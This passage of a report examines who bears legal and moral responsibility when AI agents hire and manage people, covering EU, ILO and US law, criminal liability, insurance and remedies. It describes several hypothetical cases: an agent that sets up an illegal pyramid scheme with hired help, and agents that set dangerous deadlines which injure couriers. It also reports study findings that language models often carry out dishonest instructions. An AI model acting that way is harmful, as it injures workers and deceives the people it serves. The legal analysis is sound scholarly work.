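| **Likely result** | **Covered** | **Not covered** | **Not covered** |

A marketplace such as RentAHuman is the most likely to be covered by the directive, at least for work done in the EU. The directive's preamble excludes sites that merely display offers, but RentAHuman also holds the payment and settles disputes. It could argue that the customer's agent, not the marketplace, makes the automated decisions. But the definition requires only that the service "involves the use of" automated systems, without specifying whose.

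Even if the marketplace is a platform, it may not be the employer. The presumption of employment depends on who directs and controls the work, and that may be the agent's owner. The marketplace would also have trouble explaining why an agent rejected a worker's photographs if it had never seen the agent's instructions.

A company whose agent manages its employees will often fall outside the directive. Andon Café's baristas already have employment contracts, so they do not need the presumption of employment. But they also miss out on the directive's rules about software, so a courier in Stockholm could have stronger rights against an algorithm than a barista managed by an AI agent. The directive would probably apply if the company instead sold home cleaning through a website and used an agent to assign the cleaners. Parekh and Bell point out that the directive's definition of a platform covers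 many businesses that people don't usually think of as platforms.

Employees managed only by software may also find it harder to organize. In January 2026, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a delivery area run purely through an app could not have its own works council, a body that represents employees. Parekh and Bell quote a German lawyer who explained that digital control did not replace the organizational leadership the law requires. A shop run by an agent could raise the same issue, although its fixed premises might make a difference.

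The directive's clearest gap is in how it covers private individuals. Someone whose agent emails a painter to decorate a bedroom is buying a service, just like someone who phones the painter, and it is reasonable to treat them as a customer. But an agent makes it easy for one person to hire 500 people in a week, and the directive would treat that person as a customer too, unless they were providing a service to others.

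### Other laws that could apply

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers ordinary employers as well as platforms. It generally gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but even then people can ask for human involvement and contest the result. The regulation does not apply to purely personal or household activities, which may exempt some people whose agents hire help at home.

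The EU's AI Act classifies many systems that recruit, evaluate, dismiss or assign work to people as high-risk. Employers that use these systems will have to tell workers in advance, assign competent people to oversee them, and keep logs. Lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2, 2027. The Act's duties for users of AI do not apply to personal, non-professional use.

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted a treaty on platform work by 406 votes to 8. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that governments must take steps to classify workers correctly, based mainly on how they work and get paid. Some protections, including collective bargaining and a safe workplace, apply however a worker is classified. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing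 Platform Workers* reports that the United States voted against it.

American workers therefore depend largely on state and local laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, discipline or dismissal, and has required them to tell workers when they use it for such decisions. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep related records for four years. But a measure that California voters approved in 2020 lets ride-hailing and delivery platforms treat drivers as contractors. Discrimination laws also would not help a courier if an AI agent set the same dangerous deadline for everyone.

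### When nobody gave the harmful order

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, seems a natural place to start. If a company's purchasing manager orders 500 chairs, the company usually has to pay for them, even if the manager ignored a private instruction to buy only 50. The seller can rely on the authority the manager appeared to have.

An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, because it is not a legal person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The user is still responsible for the program's promises, much as they would be for a legal agent's. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal called the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions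 "a remarkable submission". An owner whose AI agent promises a worker $24 an hour should expect to pay it.

Responsibility for injuries is harder to assign. If a human foreman carelessly sends a worker up an icy ladder, the employer usually has to pay, even if it chose and supervised the foreman well. This rule depends on the foreman having done something legally wrong, which software cannot do. A contractor hurt by following an AI agent's order may instead have to prove that the agent's owner was careless, for example because it set no safety limits. An owner could therefore reduce its liability by replacing a human manager with an agent. This gap affects employees less because many have insurance that pays for work injuries regardless of fault.

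Some laws avoid the problem by judging a system by its effects. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalized couriers by giving them less access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. Simet and Bacciarelli cite the case as an example of software punishing collective action. Strikers could lose shifts even if Deliveroo never told its software to punish them. A court could likewise find an AI agent's unfair schedule unlawful, whether or not the agent's owner knew about it.

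### Agents that hire people for unlawful ends

Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, so it is harder to apply to an order that no person intended. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, analyzes, mainly under UK law, cases where an AI agent hires people whose combined tasks amount to a crime. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to make a lot of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme with hired help. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee it, the workers may not have known about it, and a court cannot convict software.

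The main protection for workers is an old rule about "innocent agents", people who carry out someone else's crime without knowing it. Krook gives the example of a man who handed his wife a poisoned apple, which she gave to their child without knowing it was poisoned. The child died, and the court convicted the husband but not the wife. A worker who runs an errand that seems harmless would have the same defense. But someone who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking questions may be guilty, so the rule offers the least protection to workers who don't ask because they badly need the money.

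Krook considers whether each of four parties is liable in five scenarios, 20 cases in all. The party is clearly liable in only one case, where a user deliberately has an agent commit a crime. In ten cases, liability depends on facts such as what the person knew, and in the other nine the party is not liable.

These numbers make the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine outcomes without liability concern the AI, which cannot be guilty in any scenario. The police also need only one guilty person to prosecute, and the count does not show how often each scenario would occur. The analysis is more convincing when the user gave a lawful but vague goal or when the user cannot be identified. Krook notes that if the user cannot be identified, the police have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible, because the worker may be the only person they can find.

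### Who is the other party to the contract?

A contract needs at least two legal persons, and an AI agent is not one. When an agent hires a worker, the worker's contract is usually with the agent's owner, who used the agent much as a shop uses an online checkout. For example, Andon Labs is the legal employer of the staff managed by the AI agent Luna, so the staff know which company they could sue.

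A worker may have a valid claim but nobody to bring it against if they cannot find the agent's owner, or if several people set up the agent and none of them controls it. Krook describes agents that hold their own cryptocurrency and create further agents, which can leave the original user several steps removed from the agent giving the orders.

One proposal would make agents legal persons, as companies are. Krook rejects this because an agent cannot suffer punishment, and its user could open a new account and start again. Krook also discusses grouping a user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation" that could sign contracts, hold money and pay fines. But a corporation with only $2,000 could not pay for a $30,000 injury. Unless the law also required insurance, owners could use such corporations to limit their liability.

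### People cheat more when they can give a vague goal

An owner may still bear considerable moral responsibility when the agent chose a harmful method by itself, because owners can benefit from not spelling out what they want. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 people, published in *Nature* in 2025 as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

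In the basic task, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine. One group gave the machine explicit rules, such as what to report when the die showed a three. Another group only chose a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

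| Who reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A machine following the participant's explicit rules | About 75% |
| A machine given only a goal | 12–16% |

To cheat, a participant who wrote a rule had to tell the machine to report a three as a six, while one who chose "maximize profit" got a similar result without writing down a lie. Participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked people, but language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicitly forbidding the specific kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

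Random assignment makes this good evidence that a vague goal makes cheating easier. It is less clear how far the finding applies to employers. The sums were small, and some participants may have assumed that an option labeled "profit" was allowed. Injuring a courier is also much worse than misreporting a die roll, so more owners would probably hesitate. But participants knew fairly well what their machine would do, while an owner can honestly be unaware that a profit goal will lead to a dangerous deadline.

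A law that holds the owners of AI agents responsible only for harm they intended would reward them for giving vague instructions. An owner who could have ruled out an obvious danger in one sentence, and benefited from omitting that sentence, deserves some of the moral blame even without wanting anyone to get hurt.

### Why the nearest worker gets the blame

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot switched off. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little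 practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

In their 2026 interviews, Lee and colleagues found a less dramatic version of this at work. They use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for when workers still answer for outcomes that an AI system now decides. It was clearest among bank staff who had to explain the software's loan decisions. One could only apologize after the software approved one customer and denied another in a very similar situation. Some saw the software penalize people for bankruptcies caused by medical bills or natural disasters, but had little power to correct it.

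Workers can also take on responsibility by disagreeing with a system. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". If a new employee performs badly, a director who followed the AI's recommendation shares the blame with the AI, but one who chose someone else takes all of it.

The study included only 16 interviews, all in the United States, so it can identify this pattern but not show how common it is. Most of the systems it covered were also narrower than today's AI agents. Blame can also move away from people. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers at companies with AI agents on their organization chart took less responsibility for errors when they thought an "AI employee" had made them. Managers may be able to blame the software because they control the account of what happened,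 while a bank clerk facing an angry customer cannot.

A courier who works for an AI agent would be in a position more like the clerk's. If the courier runs a red light to meet the agent's deadline and hits someone, the police will find the courier at the scene. The courier broke the law and bears some responsibility. But if the investigation stops with the courier, the agent will give the next courier the same deadline.

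### Comparing the remedies

Proposals to close the gap differ mainly in whom they make responsible.

| Remedy | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The owner pays for harm the agent causes | Owners who are easy to identify and have money or insurance | The owner may be anonymous or unable to pay |
| A legal employer must stand behind the work | Regular jobs, such as shifts in a shop or daily deliveries | Costly for a single errand |
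| The marketplace takes on duties | Strangers hired for single tasks | Agents can hire people elsewhere |

An owner can be liable under a negligence rule, which requires the worker to prove that the owner was careless, or under strict liability, which makes the owner pay even after taking reasonable care. In the earlier restaurant example, a shorter deadline added $80 a day in profit but caused injuries costing an average of $120 a day. If injured couriers could prove negligence in only one case in four, the owner would pay an average of $30 a day and still gain $50. Under strict liability, the owner would lose $40 a day and have a reason to change the agent's goal.

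Krook proposes strict liability for risks that are common knowledge, and compares an agent to a dangerous animal whose keeper has to pay if it escapes. The comparison is helpful because the keeper is liable even without intending or ordering an attack. But Krook acknowledges that an owner may have no warning if an agent has never misbehaved before. A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to injuries and unpaid wages, which any owner who hires people should know are possible.

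Developers might share the cost if they sold an agent with inadequate testing or safeguards. Krook suggests judging an AI company by its systems and practices, so that a victim would not have to find one employee who foresaw the harm. Developers could reply that they cannot control what every owner asks for. That defense is stronger when the owner gave the agent a reckless goal than when the agent had a known defect.

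Krook would also extend liability to the hired workers, and suggests they may acquire a duty to check whether an agent's orders are lawful. It is reasonable to expect someone to question a suspicious request to receive a large sum of money. But strict liability would put the risk on the workers, who know least about the project, making them the crumple zone that Elish describes.

Requiring a legal employer works better for regular jobs, since it gives workers wages and insurance as well as someone to sue. But the employer has to be the company that directs the work. Otherwise, a platform can set the deadlines while a small subcontractor signs the contracts. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, has suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support such a ban on subcontracted labor. The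 European Union's directive instead requires equal protection for subcontracted workers, and suggests making the platform and the subcontractor jointly liable where appropriate. An AI agent's owner could also use a subcontractor, so that the agent gives orders to people the subcontractor employs.

An employment contract makes less sense for a half-hour errand, and could take away some of the flexibility that gig workers value. A marketplace could instead insure these jobs collectively. Suppose one task in 10,000 leads to an injury that costs $30,000. Few owners could easily pay that, but spread across all the tasks it averages $3 each. Most owners could afford that increase, which would bring a typical $25 RentAHuman listing to $28.

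The marketplace could also verify each owner's identity, show workers whether software posted a task, and keep the agent's instructions in case of a dispute. It could keep the owner's name private if it agreed to pay valid claims itself and recover the money from the owner. Having to pay claims would give it a financial reason to check who its customers are.

None of this would have helped the painter Luna found on Yelp, because the job didn't go through a marketplace for agents. For direct hires, the simplest rule would require an agent to name a legally responsible person or company before anyone starts work. Dishonest owners would ignore the rule, but workers would have a clear reason to refuse a job if the agent couldn't name anyone.
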